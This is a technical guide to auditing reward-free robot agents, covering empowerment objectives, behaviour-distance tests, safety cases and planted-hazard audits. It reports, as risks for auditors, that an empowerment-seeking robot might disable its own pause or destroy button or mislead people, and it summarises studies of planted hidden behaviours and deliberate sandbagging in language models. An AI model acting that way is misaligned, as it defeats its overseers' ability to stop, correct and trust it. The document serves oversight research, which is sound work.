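A developer might respond to these results by training the agent to increase people's control instead of its own. Salge and Polani proposed a version of this as an alternative to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which require a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself. They replaced the laws with three quantities that a robot can compute without understanding words such as "harm":

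- human empowerment, which stands in for protecting people
- human-to-robot transfer empowerment (how much a person's actions affect what the robot senses), which stands in for obedience
- the robot's own empowerment, which stands in for self-preservation.

In one of their simulations, a laser blocked a person's way but couldn't harm the robot. Human empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam and let the person through, and low when the robot stood close enough to get in the person's way. The researchers mapped these values for different robot positions and didn't test a trained robot with real people. They name the time horizon as a critical limitation, since a rule that restricts people now can protect their options later. Weighting the three quantities is also difficult, because if human empowerment always came first, it would nearly always determine the robot's action and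 the other two would hardly matter.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) made human empowerment practical to optimise in larger environments. Their method, ESR, estimates the human's influence on future states, much as EELMA does for a text agent, and uses the estimate as the assistant's reward. They tested it in the cooking game Overcooked with a simulated partner trained to imitate people, and reported the results as rewards.

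| Kitchen layout | ESR | Assistant that infers the reward | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

So an assistant can help without knowing what its partner wants, at least in this game. ESR needs to observe the human's actions, which is easy in a game but harder in a building. Myers and colleagues also point out that people sometimes want fewer options. A couple who have a child can travel to fewer places, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop them from having one.

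Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to programming assistants. Their method uses a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation of existing code is. It then trains the assistant to complete the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice. In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than an untrained one limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion. The programmers accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and deleted less of the code they had accepted.

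All the tasks were competitive programming problems. The results are good evidence that programmers liked shorter, more predictable suggestions, but the study didn't measure whether they had more control over the finished program. It also had no bystanders, such as a colleague whose code stops working after a change.

### Whose control, and how to add it up

Anyone optimising human empowerment must decide whose empowerment to optimise. Myers and colleagues assume a single person and warn that practitioners must choose carefully, given historical inequalities of power. They add that changing a sign in their method would produce an agent that reduces a chosen person's control. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticises the earlier empowerment literature for ignoring groups of people, and proposes a fair way to aggregate empowerment across people and time.

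The simplest rule is to add up everyone's empowerment, measured in bits. Yang and colleagues tried this with equal weights for the user and the bystander. In the 106 layouts with keys where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the summed objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user collected significantly less reward.

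Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, argue for a rule that gives more weight to people with little power. They first estimate the probability V that a person could achieve each possible goal g, and define that person's power as

$$W=\log_2 X,\qquad X=\sum_g V(g)^{\zeta}$$

With ζ = 2, the value used in the paper's experiment, the measure favours reliable options. Seven goals that the person can certainly reach are worth 2.81 bits, but if each attempt succeeds 80% of the time, they're worth 2.16 bits. The robot then tries to keep the sum of 1/X over everyone low.

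Suppose blocking the corridor takes some options away from one person and gives more to a second person, who already has seven. If all the options are certain, X is the number of options.

| First person's loss | Options the second person needs to break even, adding bits | Options the second person needs to break even, Heitzig and Potham's rule |
|---|---|---|
| From 7 options to 4 | 12.25 | 28 |
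| From 2 options to 1 | 14 | No number is enough |

The second row reflects a deliberate choice. Taking away someone's last binary choice raises the sum by ½, and nobody with two or more options can gain enough to offset this. An auditor could use the same rule to summarise losses among the people in a building, but should also report each person's loss, because any single total depends on a value judgement.

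Heitzig and Potham tested their objective in a gridworld with a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The gridworld contained only one person, so the experiment didn't test the rule for adding up several people's power.

Heitzig and Potham also list unwelcome behaviour that the objective might encourage. The robot could give people false beliefs about one another if that increased their total power. It could disable its own destroy button, or even its pause button if it expected to be very helpful. An agent trained this way would therefore still need the shutdown tests described earlier. They also acknowledge that in very large settings it may be unclear who counts as human.

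### The model of the person

When the simulator and the policy are available, an auditor can already measure whether the agent blocks routes, locks doors, uses up shared supplies or overrides settings. Estimates of how much control people lose as a result depend on assumptions about what those people can do. In the corridor, the estimated loss differs greatly between people, even with the same six-step limit.

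| Person | Cells with the robot docked | Cells with the robot in cell 5 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't get past the robot | 7 | 4 | 0.81 bits |
| Can squeeze past at normal speed | 7 | 6 | 0.22 bits |
| Always leaves an empty cell next to the robot | 6 | 3 | 1.00 bit |
| Can't get past, and walks at half speed | 4 | 4 | 0 bits |

The slow walker appears to lose nothing because cell 5 was already out of reach within six steps. With a limit of twelve steps, the walker loses 0.81 bits. The auditor should therefore set the time limit for the slowest person expected in the building, and check with real people whether they can and will walk past the robot.

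Other assumptions are harder to check, such as the value of β in Heitzig and Potham's measure, which represents how reliably a person picks the best available action. With ζ = 2, their formula for the ideal number of choices to offer gives about 6 for β = 2 and 19 for β = 3. If a modest change in β reverses the ranking of two versions of an agent, the auditor should report both results.

People also adapt, which Yang and colleagues leave to future work. After a few weeks, someone who keeps finding the robot in the way may stop using the corridor. The logs will then contain no blocked attempts, and a model of the person fitted to those logs would wrongly imply that they never wanted to go to the front door. Recording which routes people use before the robot arrives would help the auditor avoid this mistake.

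## Comparing behaviour across changed environments

After an audit, the agent's environment can change as well as people's habits. Somebody may move a wall, wet the floor, replace a camera or bring in a second robot. An auditor can prepare by making such changes in a simulator, one at a time, and comparing the agent's behaviour before and after each one.

Software testers use this approach when they have no oracle, meaning no rule for deciding whether a single result is correct. In metamorphic testing, they state how two results should relate to each other. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a program that computes factorials. If it returns r for n, it should return r × (n + 1) for n + 1, and a tester can check this without knowing the right value of r. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, a tool for testing reinforcement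 learning policies, write such a relation as

$$r_i(x,y)\;\Rightarrow\; r_o\big(P(x),P(y)\big)$$

where P is the program, x and y are two inputs, r_i is the relation between the inputs, and r_o is the relation that the outputs should then have. Breaking the relation reveals a fault, but satisfying it doesn't prove that the program is correct. For example, a program that always returns zero satisfies the factorial relation. Similarly, a robot that never moves will pass many tests of whether its behaviour stays the same.

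### Designing the changes

Some changes to the environment should not affect the agent's behaviour, and others should alter it in a way the auditor can predict. The table gives examples for a robot that normally drives to the middle of a room and stays there.

| Factor | Should make no difference | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Mirror the map and the starting state | In a larger room, the robot takes longer to reach the middle |
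| Dynamics | Calculate the same physics in finer time steps | On a slippery floor, the robot needs more distance to stop |
| Sensor noise | Repaint the walls | With errors in its position sensor, the robot's stopping places spread out |
| Other agents | Change the colour of a visitor's coat | With a visitor in the middle, the robot stops elsewhere |
| Episode length | Record for longer, but compare only the original steps | Over the whole run, the robot spends a larger share of its time in the middle |

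The auditor should write down a specific prediction before running each test. Gross and colleagues warn that many relations are trivial or too broad to reveal faults. They give the example of a simulated spaceship that should use more thrust when gravity doubles. Predicting only that the ship will behave differently would be much weaker.

Relations can also compare difficulty. In a test on Cart Pole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, Gross and colleagues found more than 100 cases where the policy succeeded from one starting state but failed from an easier one with the pole closer to upright. A reward-free agent has no task to succeed at, but the auditor can check whether it avoids the hazard set instead. If a robot stays off the stairs when it starts one metre away but falls down them when it starts three metres away, that is worth investigating.

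Even a mirrored map can produce a false alarm. In the empty 4 × 4 room with a four-step horizon, all four inner cells offer the same empowerment. Suppose the policy always stops on the north-western one. Mirroring the map leaves the room unchanged, so the policy still stops there, although the relation requires the north-eastern cell. Because both cells offer equal empowerment, the auditor could compare the distance to the nearest wall instead. But the exact cell matters if there is a hazard beside the north-western one.

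Everything else should stay fixed, including the frozen network, the skill inputs z, the starting states, the random events and the software versions. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, traced differences in simulated physics to different versions of two simulation packages. With one set of versions, agents reached slightly better performance in fewer training steps. If an auditor changes the layout and updates the simulator at the same time, they can't tell which change affected the agent.

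Longer episodes can make a simulator malfunction. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained two curiosity-driven agents on the video game Pong. The rallies eventually grew so long that the game's emulator began cycling through background colours and stopped responding to the agents' actions. An auditor comparing short and long episodes there would have measured the effects of a software fault as well as the agents' behaviour.

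### From rollouts to a distance

The auditor can compare behaviour in four steps.

1. *Choose features.* Pick a few variables that matter physically, such as position and speed, and divide each into bins. *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (2020) uses ten equal bins per variable. That gives 100 combinations for two variables but 10 billion for ten, so the auditor has to be selective.
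2. *Estimate state occupancies.* For each rollout, calculate the share of time the agent spent in each bin, then average over rollouts.
3. *Compute a distance* between the occupancies in the original and changed environments.
4. *Compare that distance* with the distances that arise when nothing has changed.

For the second step, *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression* (2026) weights every step of an episode equally. Discounted occupancy gives later steps less weight and covers infinitely many steps, but a recording is finite. *How does Your RL Agent Explore?* (2024) therefore rescales the weights of the recorded steps so that they add up to 1. With γ = 0.99 and 100 recorded steps, 37% of the original weight falls after the recording ends.

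Both methods require runs of equal length. Suppose a robot takes 20 steps to reach the middle of a room and then stays there. It spends 20% of a 100-step run on the way but only 2% of a 1,000-step run, so its occupancies differ although its behaviour hasn't changed.

A simple choice for the third step is the total variation distance:

$$d(p,q)=\frac12\sum_s|p(s)-q(s)|$$

Suppose an agent divides its time among three rooms. Its occupancies are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in the original environment and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) in the changed one. The distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3, so 30% of the agent's time has moved from the first room to the third, and the share of time it spends in any set of rooms differs by at most 30 percentage points between the environments.

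Total variation distance doesn't depend on how far apart the rooms are. *How Does Your RL Agent Explore?* uses the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the share of time that has moved by how far it has moved. If the rooms are in a row, one metre apart, moving 30% of the agent's time from the first room to the third gives 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 metres. Moving it to the second room gives 0.3 metres, although the total variation distance is the same in both cases.

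A distance of zero doesn't prove that the behaviour is identical. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives a case where two actions have the same effect on the state. One policy chooses the first action with probability ¼ and another with probability ¾, but both have the same state occupancy. Occupancy also discards the order of events. If such differences matter, the auditor should include actions, forces or short sequences of states among the features.

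Small differences in actions can also produce large distances. Suppose one agent never leaves a room, and another leaves with probability 1% at each step and never returns. With γ = 0.99, the second agent spends about half its discounted time outside it, so the distance is about 0.5.

### Is 0.3 a large distance?

Two sets of rollouts from the same agent in the same environment usually differ a little by chance, and a permutation test measures how much. The auditor pools the rollouts from both environments, shuffles the labels "original" and "changed", and recalculates the distance between the two groups. After many shuffles, the auditor counts how often the shuffled distance was at least as large as the real one.

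For example, suppose there are 20 rollouts in each environment, and the agent spends each rollout in just one of the three rooms. To match the occupancies above, the counts are:

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Changed environment | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The median distance over all possible shuffles is 0.2, and 21% of shuffles give 0.3 or more, so this result is weak evidence that the change had any effect. With 100 rollouts in each environment and the same occupancies, fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 would give 0.3 or more, which would be very strong evidence of an effect.

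The auditor must shuffle whole rollouts, not individual time steps. The agent's position at one step largely determines its position at the next, so 20 rollouts of 1,000 steps don't provide 20,000 independent observations, and shuffling the steps would make trivial differences look significant. More tests also produce more false alarms. An auditor who tries 20 harmless changes and flags any result that would occur by chance at most 5% of the time should expect about one false alarm.

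A non-significant result doesn't establish that a change made no difference, as the 20-rollout example shows. To support a claim of no difference, the auditor should decide in advance what distance would be acceptable, such as 0.1, and collect enough rollouts to rule out anything larger.

This test applies to one trained network. If the developer claims that a training method produces agents that can handle the new layout, the auditor needs networks trained from several seeds, and each seed counts as one observation. If the auditor tests five networks in both environments, a permutation test can swap the environment labels within each pair, which gives 2⁵ = 32 arrangements. Swapping all five pairs leaves the distance unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 6.25%, compared with about 3.1% for six seeds.

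It's also useful to compare networks trained from different seeds with each other in the original environment. Five networks give ten pairwise distances. If the median distance is 0.35, retraining with a different seed typically changes behaviour more than the new layout did, so the auditor shouldn't assume that results for one network apply to another.

### The noisy television

Sensor noise has a particularly strong effect on some curiosity-driven agents. Burda and colleagues used the reward

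$$r_t=-\log p\big(\phi(x_{t+1})\mid x_t,a_t\big)$$

where x_t is the agent's observation, a_t is its action, φ turns an observation into a list of features, and p is a learned model's prediction. The reward is high when the next observation surprises the model. In a predictable corridor, it falls as the model learns. But a television that switches channels at random, like the random screen in the companion tests for control and novelty, stays surprising forever, even if the model is perfect.

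Burda and colleagues hadn't seen this problem in their game experiments, so they designed a test for it. They placed an agent in a nine-room maze and rewarded it for curiosity and for reaching a distant goal. They then added a television and an action that changed the channel. This drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. Unlike reward-free agents, these agents had a goal to draw them away from the television, so the experiment measured how much the television interfered with a task.

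Researchers had known about the noisy TV problem since 1991, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). One remedy was to predict only features related to the agent's own actions, which filters out a television that changes by itself but fails when the agent can change the channel. Rewarding rarely visited states worked in small gridworlds, but counting visits is impractical when nearly every observation is unique.

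*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) introduces LPM, a method that rewards an agent for learning progress instead. LPM trains one network to predict the next observation and another to estimate how large the prediction error was before the latest update. The reward is that estimated earlier error minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. The first network's errors in predicting a noisy television don't shrink with training, so the reward for watching it tends to zero.

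Hou and colleagues tested this in a version of MountainCar with an extra control. Setting the control above zero froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. The table shows the share of 100 position-and-velocity bins that the agents visited during training, averaged over five seeds.

| Reward based on | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
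| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Error in predicting a fixed random network's output | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error in features related to the agent's actions | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The last row is strong evidence that the older remedy fails when the agent controls the noise. LPM's lead over model disagreement is much less certain, because its results with noise varied by about 15 percentage points between seeds. The control also freezes the car, so even an agent that doesn't seek noise would lose time whenever it used the control by accident. Running a random agent in both versions would show how much of the drop comes from these freezes.

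State coverage can make a distracted agent look better. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), a novelty-driven agent spent roughly two to four times as long in a room with a noisy television as an agent trained to reach a single goal. The novelty-driven agent's coverage was 0.91, compared with 0.36 for the single-goal agent, because the television's random patterns counted as extra states. An auditor should report time spent near the noise separately from coverage.

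These experiments tested agents while they were learning. A new television may not attract a frozen policy, but the policy may still react unpredictably to images unlike those in its training data.

### Changed dynamics

A behavioural foundation model can fail in a new environment even when the customer's reward stays the same. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) trace this to the way forward-backward models average the future visits they predict across training environments. If the open door is on the left in half the training layouts and on the right in the other half, the resulting policy may suit neither layout. The researchers found that the standard model did no better than random behaviour in two sets of randomised mazes.

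Belief-FB, the first of two remedies tested, adds a network that takes a short recording of random movement in the current environment and summarises the environment's dynamics. The forward network receives this summary as an input. Rotation-FB, the second remedy, also arranges the latent inputs z so that environments with different dynamics use different regions of the latent space. The table gives average scores on tasks in training environments and in new ones. Higher is better, but scores aren't comparable between environments.

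| Model | Mazes, seen | Mazes, new | Wind, seen | Wind, new | Friction, seen | Friction, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard forward-backward | 0.20 | 0.10 | 390 | 250 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| HILP | 0.45 | 0.25 | 410 | 410 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Told which training environment it is in | 0.92 | 0.08 | 780 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Belief-FB | 0.76 | 0.45 | 680 | 550 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.88 | 0.55 | 740 | 640 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

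The model in the third row scored highest in familiar environments and lowest in new ones, which shows the risk of testing only in the former. A test for stable performance can also mislead. HILP would pass one because its average didn't change with wind, while Rotation-FB lost 100 points but still scored higher than HILP in both conditions.

Bobrin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a narrow range of changes, and that random exploration may not work in more complex environments. An audit also needs to test the recording used as input, because recordings shorter than one 100-step episode led to poor performance in the maze tests. Collecting a recording in a real building could also be dangerous, since a robot moving at random near stairs may fall down them.

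The study could rank the models because each test had a task reward. An auditor assessing a control-seeking policy would have only the change in behaviour and the hazard set to judge it by.

### Can a small model stand in for a large one?

Retraining an agent many times is expensive, so an auditor might want to experiment on a smaller version. Wang and colleagues provide evidence against relying on smaller versions. They trained agents to reach commanded goals without demonstrations or a hand-designed reward, using networks from 4 to 1,024 layers deep. These agents weren't trained to seek control, but their learning was similarly self-supervised.

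For a simulated humanoid, increasing the network's depth from 4 to 64 layers raised the average time near the goal from about 13 to 649 steps out of 1,000. On many tasks, performance jumped at a particular depth instead of improving gradually. The 4-layer humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal, while a 16-layer one walked upright. In a maze with a wall between the start and the goal, a 64-layer humanoid struggled to get around it and collapsed. At 256 layers, the agents learned to propel themselves over the wall.

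If that wall had been a safety barrier, tests on the 64-layer agent would have suggested that the barrier worked. Using smaller networks is tempting because they train faster. In this maze, training took about 3 hours with 4 layers and 134 hours with 1,024.

The researchers also investigated why depth helped by training deep and shallow networks on the same stored experience, so that neither could benefit from exploring better. The deep network did much better when the experience came from a deep agent, but both did badly when it came from a shallow one. A small model may therefore fail to learn a behaviour because it can't represent it, or because it never collected the necessary experience.

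Such jumps don't always occur. Several other algorithms gained little or nothing beyond four layers, and when the researchers trained on fixed datasets, greater depth sharply reduced performance in two of three environments. A small model can still help the auditor find mistakes in the test procedure, or hazards to try on the large one. But the auditor should test the full-size network that the developer will deploy.

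### Interpreting a change in behaviour

Without a task reward, a change in behaviour isn't an error in itself. If a robot moves from the middle of a room to a new doorway, its objective may favour the move, and people may not need the doorway. The auditor has to check the hazard set and the list of permitted side effects to decide whether the new behaviour is acceptable.

The auditor should compare hazard entries separately, even when the overall distance is small, because the size of the distance doesn't show how dangerous a change is. A robot that starts spending 2% of its time on the stairs may have a distance of only 0.02, while one that spends 30% of its time in a different empty room has a distance of 0.3.

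Some changes to an environment can lower any agent's score, so a drop in the raw score alone doesn't show that an agent is making worse use of its options. Song and colleagues increased the number of boxes in a small gridworld from four to seven and measured how much empowerment their language-model agents achieved. Because more boxes leave fewer places to go, the researchers compared each result with the theoretical maximum for that environment. The agents' share of the maximum fell as boxes were added, and so did their task rewards.

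The auditor may also fail to test the change that matters most. Gross and colleagues tested a simulated lunar lander by varying only two starting forces. Evolutionary search and a fuzz-based search, which concentrates on sensitive inputs, each found specific clusters of failures. Random testing showed that the policy was especially unsafe when pushed down and to the right. With real buildings, the auditor also has to identify which variables to test.

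Changing one factor at a time can't reveal problems that occur only when factors change together. A robot might stop safely on a wet floor and avoid a visitor on a dry one, but hit a visitor on a wet floor. Five factors with two settings each have 32 combinations, and changing one factor at a time covers only six, including the original. The auditor can test all 32 in a simulator, or at least every pair of changes.

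If the agent keeps learning after deployment, the audit covers only an earlier version of its network. A period of stable behaviour doesn't rule out later changes. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, Hou and colleagues' learning-progress reward gradually fell as the agent ran out of things to learn, then spiked when it entered a new region after about 20 million steps. A robot that has behaved the same way for months could likewise start exploring again when somebody opens a door. The auditor can keep a frozen copy of the original network, run it and each updated version through the same set of environments, and repeat the hazard tests on the updated version.

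## From test results to a deployment decision

After testing, someone has to decide whether to deploy the agent. The auditor can help by turning counts, distances and reachable sets into claims that the evidence supports. Engineers often do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) builds one from claims, evidence, the arguments that connect them, and defeaters, which are reasons a claim might not hold.

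*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) lists three kinds of defeater. Suppose the claim is that a robot doesn't knock over shelves, and the evidence is 3,000 clean rollouts. A recording of the robot knocking one over would rebut the claim. A bug in the program that detects falling shelves would undermine the evidence. If all the rollouts started at the charging dock but the robot will start anywhere in use, that difference would undercut the inference from the evidence to the claim, even if the evidence is accurate.

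An overly broad safety claim is easy to refute. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises the headline claim that an "AI model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The supporting argument covered only one route to harm, in one internal setting, so the reviewers recommended narrowing the claim or adding arguments for the other routes. Similarly, the claim that "the robot is safe" should be narrowed to listed skills, in one building, for a stated period.

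*Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) proposes a simpler format for robots. People watch sections of the robot's behaviour and mark each one acceptable or not, and a specification sheet gives the share marked acceptable for each task. A reward-free agent has no tasks to list, but the auditor could list skills instead. The share can be high despite a serious event, since a run with 99 acceptable sections and one collision scores 99%.

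### Claims and the evidence they need

The table gives claims that the earlier tests could support for a robot with learned skills.

| Claim | Required evidence | Access needed | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each permitted skill enters the hazard set in fewer than 0.1% of runs | At least 2,995 clean rollouts per skill | Frozen policy, skill input, simulator | An entry during the test, or starting states in use that the test left out |
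| No value of z directs the robot into a hazard | Random sampling, plus a directed search that succeeds on harmless control targets | Weights, unrestricted skill input, simulator | One value of z that does |
| No sequence of actions takes the robot out of its area | A search over all possible actions | Accurate map or simulator | A missing route, or a door that staff leave open |
| The robot doesn't act to prevent a stop | Matched runs in which the same warning is or isn't followed by a stop | Skill input, simulator, training code | More avoidance when a stop follows, or a warning the robot can't interpret |
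| People can still reach the places they need | Comparison with the robot active and docked | Simulator, model of the people | A slower person who loses a route |
| Hazard rates stay low after a stated change | Paired tests before and after the change | Simulator that can represent the change | More hazard entries afterwards |
| The audit covered the hazards that arose in training | Comparison of training and audit logs, with restarts from states just before each hazard | Training records, simulator | A hazard in the training log that nobody tested |

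The evidence column leaves out empowerment scores because they don't establish any of these claims. An auditor's conclusions also depend on their access to the agent. If the developer provides eight skills through a menu and withholds the weights, the auditor can test those skills but can't say much about other values of z.

### An invented warehouse robot

Suppose a company wants to use a one-armed wheeled robot in its warehouse at night. The robot and all its results are invented. The robot's developer trained it by skill discovery, and the company picked eight useful skills, such as pushing a crate against a wall. The hazard set includes knocking stock off a shelf, blocking the fire exit, leaving the warehouse and touching a person.

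The auditor runs each of the eight skills 3,000 times in a simulator. Seven have no hazard entries, but the eighth knocks stock off a shelf four times, so the company drops it. The auditor has to test the other seven again because the company kept them for their clean results. If all eight skills had a true hazard rate of 0.1%, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one had 3,000 clean runs by luck. The auditor makes 21,000 fresh rollouts of the seven skills, and all are clean.

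This supports the 0.1% claim for each skill, but a 0.1% chance of injuring someone is far too high. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a trial safety case for a coding agent, whose top-level claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. If the warehouse robot makes 100 runs a day, it will make about 9,000 in three months. To meet the same standard, its hazard rate would have to be below about 1 in 90 million per run, and showing this would take about 270 million clean rollouts. The company therefore can't rely on rollouts alone for its most serious hazards, and needs barriers that work even if the robot misbehaves.

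The other tests give mixed results:

- *Other values of z.* A directed search finds a narrow range of z that parks the robot against the fire exit. This defeats the claim that no z is hazardous.
- *Leaving the area.* A map search finds that the robot could push open a swing door and enter the loading bay. When the auditor adds a lock to the map, the search finds no way out.
- *Stopping.* The robot presses a switch that would prevent a stop in 31 of 200 runs, and presses it in 29 of 200 runs when no stop follows. The difference is 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from about −6 to 8. The test makes a large effect unlikely, but a small one is still possible.
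- *People's routes.* One skill ends in a narrow aisle, which would keep a slow walker from reaching the exit within a minute. The claim fails for daytime use, when people are present.
- *Wet floor.* With the same seven skills, 12 of 1,000 runs on a wet floor hit a shelf, compared with none on a dry floor.
- *Training records.* Early versions of the policy pulled out another robot's charging cable. The auditor restarts the simulator just before those events, and none of the seven skills repeats them.

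The robot fails under a rule that every claim must hold, but the company can avoid most of these problems by restricting how it uses the robot. The company should find out how often the audit misses a hazard before relying on the tests that found none.

### Planting hazards to test the audit

Someone outside the audit team can make 20 copies of the policy and plant one hazardous skill in each, for example by fine-tuning the copy to hit a shelf when z falls within a small range. They mix these with 20 unaltered copies, and the team audits all 40 without knowing which were altered. Suppose the team finds 14 of the 20 planted hazards and raises no false alarms.

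If h is the chance of a hazard before the audit, d is the share of hazards the audit detects and f is its false-alarm rate, then

$$\Pr(\text{hazard}\mid\text{clean result})=\frac{h(1-d)}{h(1-d)+(1-h)(1-f)}$$

Suppose h is 10%. Of 1,000 similar agents, 100 would have a hazard, and the audit would miss 30 of them. It would also clear the 900 agents without a hazard. So 30 of the 930 clean results would be wrong, and a clean result lowers the chance of a hazard from 10% to about 3%.

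That figure is uncertain because it comes from only 20 planted hazards. The 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 46% to 88%, which puts the chance of an undetected hazard between 1.3% and 5.7%. The probability of a hazard assumed before testing matters even more. Unconstrained skill discovery often produces unsafe skills, so an auditor might reasonably start at 50%, and the same clean result would then leave a 23% chance of a hazard.

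The planted hazards also have to work. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 language models with planted behaviours before using them in tests. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unaltered model. Only seven passed. If the six planted robot hazards that the audit missed had never worked, its detection rate would be 100% (14 of 14) instead of 70% (14 of 20).

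But requiring planted hazards to be strong also makes them easier to find. A planted skill may hit the shelf every time, while a natural one might do so once in 50 runs and only from one corner. The person planting the hazards may also think of the same kinds of accident as the auditor. If natural hazards were half as easy to find as the planted ones, the detection rate would be 35%, and a clean result would lower the 10% chance only to 6.7%. The auditor should plant both weak and strong hazards, including some that require a particular starting state, and report the detection rate for each kind. Old versions of the agent are another good source because they may contain natural hazards that the developer has since fixed.

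The closest published evidence comes from audits of language models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 kinds of behaviour, such as flattery and secret political loyalties, in 56 models and tested whether an AI investigator could identify the behaviour in each. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. With that tool, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but the tool helped much less on models trained on examples of the behaviour. So the detection rate can depend heavily on how the behaviour was planted.

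Success also depended on the kind of behaviour. Using ordinary conversation, the investigator found one behaviour in 60 of 64 runs and another in only 17 of 64. The investigator could make ten guesses per run, and every model had a planted behaviour, so these success rates include no penalty for false alarms.

False alarms were a serious problem in a blind audit led by the UK AI Security Institute. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five language models, two of which had been trained to underperform on some tests. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They flagged all three harmless models and cleared one of the two underperformers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

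Five models are too few to estimate a detection rate, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that planted underperformance may be easier or harder to detect than underperformance that arises naturally. Someone auditing a robot has one advantage over the auditors in that study, because anyone can replay a rollout and check whether the shelf fell. Even so, the result is a good reason to include harmless agents with odd habits among the controls.

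### Approving the robot with conditions

The trial safety case for the coding agent is an argument that a case for deployment could be made once specified controls are in place and there is evidence that they work, not that the agent is ready now. The warehouse company could approve its robot for three months of night-time use on similar terms.

| Condition | Test result that supports it |
|---|---|
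| Use only the seven tested skills, one per run | Those skills had 21,000 clean rollouts, and the auditor didn't test switching between skills |
| Let only the shift supervisor choose a skill, and let nobody enter z directly | The search found a hazardous range of z |
| Lock the loading-bay door, and give the robot no network access to doors or other machines | The map search found a way out only through the unlocked door |
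| Keep people out while the robot is active | One skill blocked a slow walker's route |
| Log every hazard-set event | The clean rollouts can't rule out a hazard rate just below 0.1% |
| Repeat the audit after fine-tuning or a change to the building, and don't run the robot on a wet floor | The wet floor caused 12 collisions in 1,000 runs |

The auditor has to test the restrictions as well as the robot. A menu with seven buttons doesn't limit the robot to seven behaviors if a technician can send another z through a maintenance port. The controller should reject any value that isn't on the list, and the auditor should try to bypass that check. Network access matters because the map search covered only the robot's physical actions, so it would have missed the loading-bay door if the robot could open it by sending a message.

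The company needs a rule for when logged events require stopping the robot. One serious event, such as touching a person, should be enough to stop it. For minor hazards, the company can compare the number of events with the audit's limit. At a rate of 0.1%, 500 runs would produce three or more events only about 1.4% of the time, so three events in the first 500 runs would be strong evidence that the true rate is higher. Staff should also stage some events, such as pulling a box off a shelf, to check that the log records them.

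After fine-tuning, the developer should audit all seven skills again, even if the goal was to improve only one. The skills share a network, so changing its weights for one skill can change the others. The coding agent's safety case is meant to cover updates over the following three months, but the warehouse audit provides no evidence about future versions of the policy. If the building changes, the company can keep the same network but should repeat the map search and any tests the change affects.

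### What current rules require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is the law that most clearly covers this robot. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. It covers robots sold or put into service in the EU, but exempts machinery designed for temporary research use in laboratories, which would include many experimental robots trained without a task reward.

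The regulation's definitions describe machinery as parts joined "for a specific application" and don't mention training rewards, so the manufacturer has to name a use even if training didn't involve one. If the manufacturer named "moving crates with seven listed skills", the auditor would have an intended use but would still have to decide which behaviour is acceptable.

A summary from the European Parliament lists six categories of product that need a third-party assessment. Two of them involve machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" that ensures a safety function. A learned system that stops the robot when someone approaches could fall into these two categories, but skills that only move crates probably wouldn't. Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", so it's unclear whether the term covers a network that stops learning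 before deployment.

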